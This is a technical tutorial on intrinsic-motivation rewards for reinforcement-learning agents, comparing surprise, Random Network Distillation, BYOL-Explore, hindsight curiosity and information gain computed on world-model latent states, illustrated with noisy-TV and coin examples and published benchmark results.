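# Curiosity, information gain and empowerment computed on the latent states of world models

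## World models, latent states and two kinds of uncertainty

Intrinsic motivation, in machine learning, means giving an artificial agent a reward for exploring its surroundings, alone or on top of a reward for completing a task. The agent computes this reward itself, from its own model or experience. The four main families of proposals reward prediction error, information gain, learning progress and control over what happens next. Many recent agents compute these quantities inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Such a model compresses each situation into a compact code, the latent state, and uses it to predict the next latent state rather than the next camera image. What counts as surprising or under the agent's control therefore depends on what information the latent state retains.

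### Task rewards and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This works well when rewards are dense, as with a running game score, because almost every action then brings some evidence of its worth. Sparse rewards bring no evidence until the agent stumbles on one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

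The usual remedy adds a second term to the reward. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write it as

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t,$$

with $r^{e}_t$ for the task (or "extrinsic") reward, $r^{i}_t$ for the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ for the weight of the second against the first. A maze experiment shows how much the extra term can matter. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal, and paid it a single point for arriving. Agents with the task reward alone never reached the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. In preliminary runs on five Atari games with sparse rewards, the same researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01 without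 tuning it, and scores rose in four of the five.

An agent can also train without a task reward, using only the intrinsic reward. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore this way and specified its tasks only after it had learned a world model.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Most intrinsic rewards build on three quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it:

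$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, an example from Belikov's (2026) tutorial *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports heads. The probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the divergence of the new belief from the old one is about 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, so swapping the distributions generally changes the value.

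Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

The coin has an entropy of 1 bit before the report and about 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information between coin and report is about 0.53 bits. This matches the KL figure because mutual information always equals the average KL divergence between the belief after an observation and the belief before it, and here the divergence is the same whichever side the witness reports.

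### Inside a Dreamer-style world model

Richard Sutton introduced the idea of learning behaviour inside a model in 1991, with Dyna. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber extended it to simple visual environments by joining an image-compressing network to a recurrent one, and several generations of an agent named Dreamer followed. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) summarises this history. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced the third generation, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Some later variants replace the recurrent network with a transformer, but DreamerV3 remains a common reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents it as representative of the whole approach.

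Suppose the agent has just taken the action $a_{t-1}$. The world model then goes through one cycle:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:}\quad & h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\
\text{latent prior:}\quad & \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)\\
\text{latent posterior:}\quad & z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t\sim p(\hat x_t\mid h_t,z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The model first updates its recurrent state $h_t$, a running summary of everything up to and including the last action. This update is deterministic. Before the next image $x_t$ arrives, a small network called the dynamics predictor uses $h_t$ alone to produce the latent prior, a probability distribution over the stochastic part of the code, $z_t$. Once the image arrives, the encoder combines it with $h_t$ to produce a second distribution over $z_t$, the latent posterior. The model draws $z_t$ from the posterior,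 and $h_t$ and $z_t$ together form the latent state. Because $z_t$ is a random draw, the model can represent an action with several possible outcomes, which a purely deterministic summary could not. In DreamerV3, $z_t$ is a set of discrete variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, while two other networks predict the task reward and whether the episode continues.

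The distance between prior and posterior shows how far the observation departed from the forecast. A large distance means that the model has revised its estimate of the current situation, but not necessarily that it has learned anything about how the world works. For example, observing the result of a coin toss changes the model's estimate of which side is up, but does not change what it has learned about how coins land.

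Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses over all time steps,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}.$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the negative log probability of the actual image, reward and continuation signal, so it favours a code from which the decoder can recover the picture. The other two losses measure the divergence of posterior from prior, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. The dynamics loss $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ improves the forecast by changing only the prior. The representation loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$, which has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, changes only the posterior to make the code easier to forecast.

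A constant code, which carries no information, would minimize the last two losses. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch both losses off whenever the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). They also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the prior and posterior, so that no outcome has probability zero and the divergence cannot grow without limit.

The reconstruction and representation losses conflict wherever a scene contains unpredictable detail. The reconstruction loss favours keeping the detail in the code, and the representation loss penalises keeping it. Hafner and colleagues note that the right balance used to vary with the environment, because complex 3D scenes are full of detail that is useless for control, while in some games a single pixel can matter. Their fixed weights work well enough for task performance. A curiosity reward computed on the same code depends on the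 same balance, although nobody chose it with curiosity in mind. Other designs handle the conflict differently. *MuDreamer* (2024), for instance, removes image reconstruction, and with it the main pressure to retain every visible detail.

The policy learns without interacting with the environment. Each imagined trajectory starts from a latent state that the model has inferred from stored experience. A network called the actor chooses an action, the recurrent state advances, and the model draws the next $z_t$ from the latent prior, since an imagined step has no image to encode. The reward predictor supplies a reward for each step. DreamerV3 continues the trajectory for 16 steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that horizon. Training then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without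 further search, and its experience is added to the stored data that the world model learns from. Hafner and colleagues report that this procedure, with one set of hyperparameters, beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks.

### Why the reward moves into the latent space

An exploration method can use a world model by replacing the predicted task reward with an intrinsic one. Working with latent states saves computation because they are small, so an agent can roll out thousands of possible futures in parallel without generating images. Raw pixels are also a poor basis for measuring novelty. When Burda and colleagues rewarded prediction error on raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment they compared, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error.

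The other reason is planning. An agent that can evaluate novelty on imagined latent states can head for places it has not yet visited. Older curiosity methods computed the reward only after the agent acted, from the difference between prediction and result. As Sekar and colleagues observe, such an agent returns to places that were novel when it visited them but no longer are. Some intrinsic rewards still have this limitation in a world model. An imagined step has a prior but no posterior, so the agent can compute the distance between the two only after it has acted. It cannot plan with a reward based on that distance unless it learns to predict the reward itself.

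Computing the reward in a learned latent space makes it less stable. Burda and colleagues say a code for curiosity should be compact, contain all the important information, and be stable, but a learned code is not stable while it is still learning. Any exploration reward drifts as novel things become familiar. A reward on learned latents also drifts because the encoder keeps changing how it represents things the agent has already seen, so the reward for the same event can change even if nothing new has happened.

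The latent code also determines which events can produce a reward. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a TV that shows random images whatever the channel. The paper's encoder learns to give neighbouring frames similar codes. Successive images therefore get nearly the same code even though they are still random, and the world model predicts that code easily, so the agent gets little reward for watching.

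The agent's choices determine which data the encoder learns from. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) studies this effect by comparing an agent whose states were fixed grid coordinates with a DreamerV3 agent that learned its states from pixels while exploring. The DreamerV3 agent's exploration shaped its representation, which in turn shaped its rewards for exploring. Much of the earlier work avoided this feedback by computing intrinsic rewards on states defined by hand.

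### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Someone who has rolled an unfamiliar die once does not know whether it is loaded. A thousand rolls will show whether it is, but the next roll will still be uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data is collected. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain why the difference matters for exploration. An agent rewarded for epistemic uncertainty favours events that it cannot yet predict but could learn to predict, while an agent rewarded for aleatoric uncertainty may never leave the source of the randomness.

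A prediction error is a single number that does not identify its own cause. Burda and colleagues trace such errors to four causes. First, the model may have had too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty). Second, the outcome may be random (aleatoric uncertainty). Third, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple for the pattern it has to learn. Fourth, training may have failed to find a good solution that exists. Only the first cause makes prediction error a useful guide for exploration.

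Missing information is a particular problem because it can look like randomness. The order of a shuffled deck is fixed, but each card seems random to an agent that cannot see the deck. An agent's errors can therefore persist even in a world without true chance. The practical question is whether more experience would reduce the error of this particular agent, given its sensors and model.

### The noisy TV

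A noisy TV is any source of endless, unpredictable and unlearnable observations that attracts a curious agent. The classic example is a screen of white noise, and a coin that the agent can keep tossing is another.

The problem has two forms. In the first, the noise is already in the scene and keeps changing regardless of what the agent does. The agent can escape it by looking elsewhere, and an encoder that retains only what actions can influence might remove it entirely. In the second, an action triggers the noise, as when the agent holds a remote control and each press brings up a random picture. The agent causes this noise, so an encoder that discards only what the agent cannot influence would keep it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues focused their method on the second form because several earlier remedies had failed on it.

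Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested both forms in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. They covered the lower right quarter of an agent's view with noise while it searched 3D mazes for goals worth 10 points each. The noise changed at every step in one version, and only when the agent used a special action in the other. An agent rewarded for prediction error scored 23.8 points on average without noise, 7.7 in the first version and 7.6 in the second. An agent with no intrinsic reward also fell, from 27.0 points to 11.6 and 9.8, so most of the drop seems to come from the difficulty of learning from a partly obscured image rather than from attraction to the noise.

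The same study found better evidence in mazes without a TV. The standard controls include a button that fires a weapon, and firing, like pressing a TV remote, changes the picture in ways that are hard to predict. On the harder levels, the agent with the prediction-error reward learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

### A room with three devices

We can compare the different rewards on equal terms in a small imaginary room. It contains a TV, a curtain and a panel, and has no task reward.

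The TV is blank until the agent presses its button. Each press shows one of 256 equally likely pictures, drawn independently of earlier presses. The curtain hides a single picture, also one of 256. That picture never changes, and the agent does not know which one it is until it looks. The panel has four buttons, and each button always lights its own lamp.

For an agent that knows these rules, the best initial forecast gives every picture a probability of 1/256, both for the TV and for the curtain. One look behind the curtain permanently removes this uncertainty, but even a thousand presses of the TV button don't change the forecast for the next press. An agent new to the room doesn't know the rules. It could think the TV follows a long hidden pattern, and only repeated presses would provide evidence against that. The agent learns little more from the panel after the first several presses,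 but the panel keeps responding reliably to whatever the agent chooses.

All of this assumes that the encoder gives each picture its own latent state. If the encoder records only that some picture is visible, pressing the TV button has one predictable result. The latent state then leaves out both the TV's noise and the differences between the 256 pictures that might hang behind the curtain.

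## Rewarding prediction error in a learned latent space

The simplest intrinsic reward is surprise. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent in proportion to its model's prediction error on the transition it has just made. As *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) restates the proposal,

$$r^{i}_t\propto\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert,$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the next state that the model predicted from the current state and action. The agent seeks out transitions that its model predicts badly. The model trains on the data collected there, its error falls, and other transitions become more rewarding.

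### The case for surprise

Rewarding prediction error takes almost no extra computation, because a world model already computes this error in order to train. The agent needs only one model and no separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. The main alternative trains several models and compares their predictions. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that such ensembles are hard to scale to large networks and that their members often converge too early on the same outputs.

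There is also a theoretical argument. Write $\tau$ for the true dynamics of the environment and $\tau_\eta$ for the model's version of them, and measure surprise as a negative log probability. The expected reward for an action then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log \tau_\eta(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\big]=H(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\tau_\eta).$$

Training can remove the divergence, which is the model's own error, but it cannot change the entropy $H$, which comes from the environment. If every action has only one possible result, the entropy is zero and surprise measures only the model's error. Many video games come close to this, and the best results for surprise come from them.

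When outcomes are random, the reward falls only to their entropy and stays there. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that in environments with highly noisy transitions, an agent trained on Schmidhuber's 1991 reward does no better than a random policy. Methods developed after Schmidhuber's still reward prediction error but change what the model has to predict.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of each leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels will keep watching the leaves, even though they are irrelevant to it. They argue that a good encoding should represent whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and leave out the rest.

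Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns such a code through inverse dynamics, the task of inferring an action from the situations before and after it. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state into a feature vector, and one network guesses the action from two successive vectors. A second network, the forward model, predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. Its error is the reward:

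$$\hat a_t=g\big(\phi(s_t),\phi(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad \hat\phi(s_{t+1})=f\big(\phi(s_t),a_t\big),$$

$$r^{i}_t=\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The scaling factor $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. The encoder has to keep whatever the action changed so that the action can be predicted from the code. Pathak and colleagues reason that training doesn't push it to keep anything else, so the code should omit the leaves and their motion should bring no reward.

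They tested the module in a 3D maze of nine rooms built on the game Doom, where the only task reward was a single point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, an agent trained on the task reward alone never found it, while the ICM agent always did. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent reached a perfect score in two of its three runs, and an agent rewarded for pixel errors did so in none of its three. In Super Mario Bros., the ICM agent crossed more than 30% of the first level with no reward from the game. It learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way, presumably because dying would have kept it from seeing anything new.

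The Mario experiments also show what happens when an agent stops encountering surprises. Crossing a pit 38% of the way through the level takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in gets no sign that anything lies beyond. The policy learned on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but 97.5 after more training there on curiosity alone. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a certain point and had already learned everything before it, so the reward was close to zero and the policy slowly degraded.

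In the noise test of ICM, white noise replaced 40% of the agent's view, and the agent still achieved a perfect score when it started 270 steps from the goal. But the noise flickered regardless of what the agent did, which makes this an easier test than a noisy TV that the agent can control.

### A TV that the agent can switch

The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) compared several codes under the same training procedure. Besides raw pixels, which did badly, it tested inverse-dynamics features, the features of a fixed random network, and the code of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The autoencoder's code was unstable. Random features, which are not learned, typically worked about as well as any others. One advantage is that they never change, so the reward for a familiar event cannot drift because the encoder changed.

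The study then added a TV to its nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Agents with inverse-dynamics features and agents with random features both learned to reach the goal much more slowly than before. Some eventually reached it consistently when the run was very long.

The result for inverse-dynamics features is consistent with how they are trained. The inverse loss gives the encoder no reason to keep details that are irrelevant to the agent, but it doesn't penalise them either. If a code already contains everything that reveals the action, adding an irrelevant detail leaves the loss as low as before, because the network that guesses the action can ignore it. Even a code that copied the whole image could minimise the loss. The forward loss would penalise the added detail if it were unpredictable, but as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) notes, ICM's encoder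 receives gradients only from the inverse loss. Whether noise survives in the code therefore depends on network size, initialisation and training.

When the agent can switch the TV's picture, the inverse loss can even favour keeping the noise in the code. Suppose that each picture on the TV in the imaginary room stays on the screen until the next press, and that nothing else in view shows whether the agent pressed. The encoder processes each image separately, so a press is visible in the code only if the old and new pictures have different codes. A code that sorts the 256 pictures into $k$ equal groups will change after a fraction $1-1/k$ of presses, which is half of them with two groups and 255 out of 256 when every picture has its own code. Keeping more of the picture in the code therefore helps the network guess the action, but it also gives the forward model more unpredictable information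 to predict. Each press produces $\log_2 k$ bits of surprise that training cannot remove.

This may also be why the agent in Savinov and colleagues' maze kept firing until it ran out of ammunition. Its prediction-error reward came from ICM, and a weapon's flash is good evidence that the agent has just fired.

### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues removed the randomness from the prediction problem itself. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses a target network $f$ with random weights that never change. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is its remaining error on the newest observation:

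$$r^{i}_t=\big\lVert\hat f(x_{t+1})-f(x_{t+1})\big\rVert^2 .$$

The predictor network estimates the target network's output on an image already observed, rather than what will happen next, so there is always one right answer. With suitable architectures, the predictor can also represent the target exactly. This leaves lack of training data as the main source of error, so the reward mostly measures how little the new observation resembles earlier ones. In principle, the predictor could learn to imitate the target on every input, and the reward would then stop detecting novelty. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that other digit fell only as the number of examples increased.

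In the room, RND's reward for the TV eventually disappears. The TV has only 256 pictures, and seeing each at least once takes about 1,570 presses on average. After enough repetitions, the predictor matches the target's output for all of them. A screen of white noise has no such limit, because the same image practically never returns.

The experiments on six Atari games included a direct comparison with ordinary curiosity. Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction problem, so that the predictor had to forecast the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action. These were the final average scores:

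| Game | No intrinsic reward | Forward-prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Sticky actions explain the forward-prediction agent's 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The tests used this standard way of adding chance to Atari games, in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent standing near a doorway therefore can't know whether its next step will take it into the next room. The agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms, where this randomness kept its prediction error from ever disappearing, as a noisy TV would.

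An RND agent with no task reward found more than half of the rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21 of the 24. RND is weak at long-term planning. The level's final two doors need keys, which the agent usually spent earlier on doors that were easier to find. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it also tended to keep jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations continue to look novel because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

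RND also does without a model of consequences. It can identify an unfamiliar observation, but it learns nothing about which action leads there.

### BYOL-Explore

BYOL-Explore, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes back to predicting consequences. It trains the representation and the dynamics model with a single loss, which also serves as the reward. Jarrett and colleagues later built on the method.

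An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and a recurrent network combines these vectors with past actions into a summary of the history, $b_t$. From there a second recurrent network rolls forward without seeing any further observations, using only the actions the agent went on to take, and predicts the code of each later observation. A slowly changing copy of the encoder provides the correct answers. Its weights are a moving average of the encoder's weights, and no gradient passes through it. For one step ahead, with prediction $\hat w_{t+1}$ and target $w_{t+1}$, the loss is

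$$\mathcal L_t=\left\lVert\frac{\hat w_{t+1}}{\lVert\hat w_{t+1}\rVert_2}-\frac{w_{t+1}}{\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Both vectors have length one after the division, so the loss depends only on the angle between them and lies between 0 and 4. In the Atari experiments the rollouts were eight steps long. The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors of all the rollouts that predicted it, which started between one and eight steps earlier.

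The method needs no image decoder, inverse model or ensemble. Jarrett and colleagues credit it with superhuman scores on Atari's hard-exploration games and a much simpler design than comparable agents. It is the strongest example of prediction error working as a reward in environments with little randomness. However, it has no special protection against noise, and Jarrett and colleagues' experiments show that it fails quickly when noise is present.

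### The divergence between latent posterior and latent prior

A Dreamer-style model contains another measure of surprise, the divergence between its forecast of the latent state and its estimate after seeing the image:

$$r^{i}_t=\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big).$$

*DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a world model for exploration by automated vehicles, adds this quantity to the task reward. The paper lists as an advantage that the reward needs no additional networks, since the model already has both distributions. Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) proposed a closely related reward called latent Bayesian surprise. They reported that it took little computation and still worked well in tests with random transitions.

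Some writers also call the divergence information gain, although a revised estimate of the current situation need not involve any learning. The TV and the curtain show the difference. Suppose the latent state gives each of the 256 pictures its own value and the model already knows that they are equally likely. Before a press, the prior gives each value a probability of 1/256. Afterwards the posterior is certain of one of them. The divergence is

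$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=1\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{1/256}=8\ \text{bits}.$$

Every later press has the same prior and the same kind of posterior, so it also gives 8 bits. (With DreamerV3's 1% of uniform probability mixed in, a single 256-valued variable would give about 7.84 bits.) The first look behind the curtain also gives 8 bits, but once the model has learned which picture hangs there, further looks give none. The first reward is therefore the same whether the agent sees a fact it can use later or a random event that doesn't help it predict the next one.

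If the latent state records only that some picture is visible, both distributions put all their probability on the same value and the reward is 0 from the start. If the code instead sorts the pictures into 16 equal groups, the reward is 4 bits. The TV behaves the same way in all three cases, so the differences in reward come only from the code.

The general formula has the same two parts as the one for prediction error. Let $\bar q(z\mid h)$ be the average of the posteriors over all the images that could come next. Then

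$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big]=I(z;x\mid h)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The second part falls as the prior learns to forecast. The first part, the amount of unpredictable detail that the code takes from the image, can shrink only if the encoder drops that detail. Mazzaglia and colleagues' good results under randomness are compatible with this, because a model may leave noise out of its latent state and treat it as reconstruction error, depending on the balance of its training losses. DreamerV3's loss also stops penalizing the divergence below 1 nat, so a reward computed from the divergence could stay above zero even after training has finished.

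### Curiosity in Hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues want to use prediction error even though outcomes can be random. They propose to measure understanding by how well the agent can reconstruct an outcome once it knows the random part. In their example, a player bets that a hidden die shows six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards the player can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, and the rules then explain the loss. A player who didn't know the rules could not have made sense of the result even in hindsight.

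The method adds a hindsight code $Z$. A generator network looks at the state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces $Z$. The predictor, now a reconstructor, receives $Z$ together with the state and action. The reward is

$$r^{i}=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E\big\lVert x_{t+1}-f_\eta(x_t,a_t,Z)\big\rVert_2^2+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(Z\mid x_t,a_t)}{p_\theta(Z)}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The models train to reduce this quantity while the policy seeks it out. The first term makes $Z$ carry whatever the reconstructor cannot work out for itself. Alone, it would allow $Z$ to copy the entire outcome, every error would vanish, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The second term prevents this by requiring $Z$ to be independent of the state and action. In practice an additional network estimates this term, by learning to tell the $Z$ that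 belongs to a transition from the $Z$s of other transitions.

For the TV, $Z$ can encode the 8 bits that identify the picture, so the reward for pressing fades. The curtain's picture is always the same. If $Z$ encoded it, $Z$ would take one particular value whenever the agent looked there and would no longer be independent of the state and action. The predictor therefore has to learn the picture, and the agent gets a reward until the predictor has learned it.

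Jarrett and colleagues prove that for a small enough $\lambda$ the reward is at least the divergence between the true dynamics and the model. They also prove that the reward reaches zero at the optimum, provided the networks can represent the true dynamics. Ordinary prediction error also meets the first condition, but it stays above zero at the optimum when the environment has randomness.

The hindsight agent, which adds the hindsight code to BYOL-Explore, was first compared with BYOL-Explore and RND in a small maze without task rewards, by counting how many of four markers each agent reached. Without noise, all three reached all four markers. When the blocks in the maze moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two markers, while the other agents explored everything. In the hardest version, choosing to do nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore chose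 that action endlessly, RND also did much worse, and the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise.

The Atari results are consistent with this. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did about equally well, so adding hindsight didn't hurt performance when there was little noise to remove. The hindsight agent also scored far higher in Bank Heist, which has natural traps for curious agents because banks reappear in random places and bombs go off at unpredictable times.

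A diagnostic test supports the explanation. The researchers added a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of each frame, with probabilities that depended on the last action. An ordinary predictor got the scene right but not the strip, while a predictor given $Z$ got both right. A network given only $Z$ and the action could reproduce the strip but not the scene, as expected if $Z$ held the noise and little else.

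The separation is imperfect, as the reconstruction error came close to zero without reaching it and some predictable information leaked into $Z$. The code also needs enough dimensions to hold the noise, but a very large code makes independence harder to enforce, and the right size is rarely known in advance. These experiments used 256 dimensions without tuning that number. The evidence is also weaker than one might expect from the number of games, because the main experiments had three runs per condition and the test on ten Atari games had only one. Finally, the generator needs the actual outcome to produce $Z$, so this reward, like the divergence between posterior and prior, can't be computed in imagined futures.

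### Robots and vision-language agents in 2026

Recent work uses surprise to collect better training data as well as to reach distant goals. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, train a vision model by letting simulated robot arms choose their own movements. Their system, DySCOVER, rewards both the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the new camera image and a recurrent world model's error in predicting the next latent state. On 3,000 images from random robot poses, the policy with both rewards produced a vision model with 6.8% less reconstruction error than a policy rewarded for reconstruction error alone. Rewarding prediction error alone gave a 3.7% improvement, about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

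The raw prediction error had a side effect. Large, abrupt movements change the latent state a lot and are therefore harder to predict, so the reward favoured them. The final version compares the current error $e$ with the error $b$ that a slowly updated network expects in that situation:

$$\bar r_t=\max\big(0,\ \log e-\log b\big).$$

This raised the improvement to 14.5% and made the movements smoother. When the researchers put objects into the scene, the robot displaced them by a maximum of 17.9 cm on average, compared with 12.2 cm under the image-only reward. The study measures image reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether the resulting vision model helps a robot perform tasks.

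*What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expects to see. The paper's method, GLANCE, takes the model's internal vector at the end of that written prediction and uses a small network, the projector, to map it into the space of visual codes. The reward is the difference between the mapped vector and the code of the actual next image, measured with the same normalised error as in BYOL-Explore.

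Across five kinds of task, from box-pushing puzzles to robot manipulation, GLANCE raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.80 when the other rewards were sparse. With dense rewards, which included grades for the quality of the agent's reasoning, it raised the score from 0.81 to 0.86. The largest gain was in manipulation with a simpler training method, where the score rose from 0.25 to 0.66.

Li and colleagues also found that the projector learned its mapping too quickly, so the error disappeared and exploration stopped while there was still much to discover. They therefore reset the projector to random weights whenever the error levels off. After each reset the error jumps, and the success rate then rises again. But a reset also makes the whole environment surprising again when nothing in it has changed, so a large error can mean either that the agent has found something new or that the projector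 was recently reset.

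## Rewarding information gain, estimated by ensemble disagreement

A surprising observation helps an agent learn only if it changes the agent's later predictions. An information-gain reward measures this change as the distance between the agent's beliefs about how its world works before and after the observation.

### Total uncertainty minus noise

Information gain comes from statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley used Shannon's information theory to derive a way to score experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An agent without a task is in a similar position, and each of its actions serves as an experiment.

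Let $w$ stand for the unknown parameters of the environment's dynamics and $p(w)$ for the agent's current beliefs about them. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and sees the next observation $x'$, and Bayes' rule turns $p(w)$ into $p(w\mid s,a,x')$. The information gain is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old. Before acting, the agent doesn't know $x'$, so it averages over the observations it expects:

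$$\mathbb E_{x'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(w\mid s,a,x')\,\|\,p(w)\big)\big]=I(x';w\mid s,a)=H(x'\mid s,a)-\mathbb E_w\big[H(x'\mid w,s,a)\big].$$

The term $H(x'\mid s,a)$ is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. The subtracted term is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent knew the true parameters, so the difference is the epistemic uncertainty.

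For an agent that knows the rules of the imaginary room, the expected gain from the TV is zero, because the total uncertainty and the noise are both 8 bits. The total uncertainty for the curtain is also 8 bits, but $w$ includes which picture hangs behind it. An agent that knew $w$ would have no uncertainty left, so the expected gain is the full 8 bits. The divergence between latent posterior and latent prior was 8 bits in both cases.

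Expected gain has another advantage for reinforcement learning, which maximises sums of rewards. The gains from successive observations add up to what the agent learns from all of them together:

$$I(x_1,x_2;w)=I(x_1;w)+I(x_2;w\mid x_1).$$

The second term assumes that the agent has already updated its beliefs on $x_1$. Practical methods often skip that update when they plan.

### A coin of unknown bias

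Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $\theta$, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally likely on the first flip, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The noise term is the entropy of a coin averaged over all possible biases:

$$\int_0^1\big[-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta=\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.72\ \text{bits}.$$

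The expected gain is therefore about 0.28 bits. Now suppose the coin is fair and the agent has seen equal numbers of heads and tails:

| Flips so far | Average surprise at the next flip | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.00072 bits |

The surprise never falls, while the gain per flip shrinks roughly as $1/(2n)$ nats, or $0.72/n$ bits, after $n$ flips. A thousand flips produce about 1,000 bits of surprise in total, but the agent's beliefs about the bias move only about 4 bits from where they started.

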